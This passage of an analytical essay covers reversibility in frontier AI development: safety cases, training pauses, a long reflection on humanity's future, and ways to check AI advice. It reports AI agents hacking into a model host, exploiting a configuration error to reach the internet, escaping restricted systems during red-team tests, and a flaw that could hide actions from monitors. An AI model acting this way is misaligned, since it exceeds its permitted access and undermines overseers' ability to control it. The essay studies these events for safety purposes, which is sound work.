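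Someone could still discover a better retraining method a year after that test, when nobody could recall the weights. The developer should therefore estimate how much outsiders could improve the model's capabilities over the years people will use it. To address the curse, it could also give its evidence to other developers and a public body, have each judge it privately, and wait if most object. A company cannot make this arrangement work if its rivals refuse to join.

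### Starting and resuming a training run

A training run is easier to reverse, because the developer can stop it and delete the model, but the developer cannot always undo what the model has already done to other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

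In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

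IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious safety alert in time. These rules are sensible, but all the reviewers work for a company that falls behind competitors when it waits. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company or its customers later use the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

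OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the problems. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

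This was a serious test because it found real weaknesses, but a list of repaired flaws does not show how many remain. OpenAI could estimate that number by having two teams search separately. If each team found 20 flaws, and 10 of those were found by both, the estimated total would be 40 (20 × 20 / 10). The teams would have found 30 of these and missed 10. Two teams of similar AI agents would probably find the same easy flaws, so the true total could be higher than the estimate.

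Outside review was limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they reported in late October. The news accounts do not mention any outsider who had to approve the decision to resume training.

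In November OpenAI said a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to staff use and then public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its safety advisory group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee oversees them. A stronger rule would require the advisory group, the board committee and a reviewer outside the company to review every decision above a fixed level of risk.

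InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also slowed down, delaying the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said this had nothing to do with any safety incident. But its formal commitment to stopping has weakened. Semafor and Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, since one company's pause does little if a less careful rival takes its place. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause when the race is close.

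On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. The proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced. It would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures and that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts they are hard to compare between companies.

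The flawed-argument formula also applies to these safety cases, where the probabilities are larger. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a disastrous escape at one in 1,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and the risk given a flaw is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then about 0.6 per cent, six times the developer's figure. Physicists could compare their colliders with cosmic rays, but AI developers have no natural record of systems more capable than their own, so they have less reason to assume that a flaw in the argument would be harmless.

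### Postponing choices about the long-term future

Some choices might fix humanity's course permanently even if nobody died. A government might use powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove, or people might build systems that enforce one set of values forever. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself, then take time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future it wants. William MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People in earlier centuries widely accepted slavery, and if they had made their values permanent, nobody could have corrected that mistake. Our own values may contain similar errors.

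This is the argument for option value on the largest scale, and it depends on the same conditions. Suppose people today have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two permanent futures, and a century of study would raise that to 80 per cent. If each year carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would leave no choice to make, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the century. Waiting then leads to the better future about 72 per cent of the time. Waiting does worse than choosing now if the yearly risk is above about 0.29 per cent. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, which would still narrowly favour waiting in this example. The example also shows why he wants to reduce that risk first.

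The economist Robin Hanson has argued against a long reflection. Preventing everyone from making a permanent choice might require something close to a world government, which could block useful change and refuse to give up its power when the reflection ended. Postponing one irreversible choice could therefore mean making another. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, since some institutions would have to become permanent to stop people from making everything else permanent.

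Another objection is that people could reflect on the same arguments for a century and still disagree, and those who lose power or wealth by waiting have little reason to cooperate. Delay could also leave people suffering from diseases that advanced technology might have cured.

These objections are convincing against a general halt to change but weaker against postponing particular acts. A country can give a powerful AI system authority for five years instead of permanently, and require a new vote to renew it. A treaty on space settlement can forbid permanent claims without halting change on Earth. Each rule should state what people hope to learn before it expires.

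AI companies now use similar arguments. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the decision whether to let AI improve itself without human direction must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The company has not shown how the public could make such a choice before competition pushes companies to go ahead.

### Using AI advice that nobody can check against results

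AI might help people think through such questions, but nobody can test its advice by waiting to see what happens. Unlike a breast-screening program, an AI advising on humanity's permanent course would never build up a record of results, and a mistake might destroy the chance to learn from it.

Researchers have proposed several partial tests. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for contradictions in answers that they cannot mark as right or wrong. In one example, an AI acting as a judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a serious crime to his record. Contradictions like this can expose a bad adviser, but passing the test does not show that an adviser is good, because a system can be consistent and still wrong.

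In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hope that exposing a false claim will be easier than defending it. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Success would be encouraging, but it may not carry over from factual questions to moral ones, and two similar models may both miss the same objection.

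Researchers could also train a model only on texts written before 1800 and ask it about slavery. If it endorsed the arguments against slavery even though most people at the time did not, that would be some evidence that it could correct errors in its sources. But abolitionists were already writing by then, so the model might only be repeating them. The researchers would also be judging the answer by their own values, and an adviser on the long-term future should help examine those values too.

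Because none of these tests establishes that the advice is right, people should use AI for work they can check. It can look for errors in each step of a long calculation, find objections that a committee missed, or suggest a reversible way to get most of the same benefit. The committee should ask several systems without showing them its preferred answer, and have people argue the case in their own words. If nobody can do that without the AI's help, the committee cannot look for flaws in the argument and should not make a permanent choice based on it.
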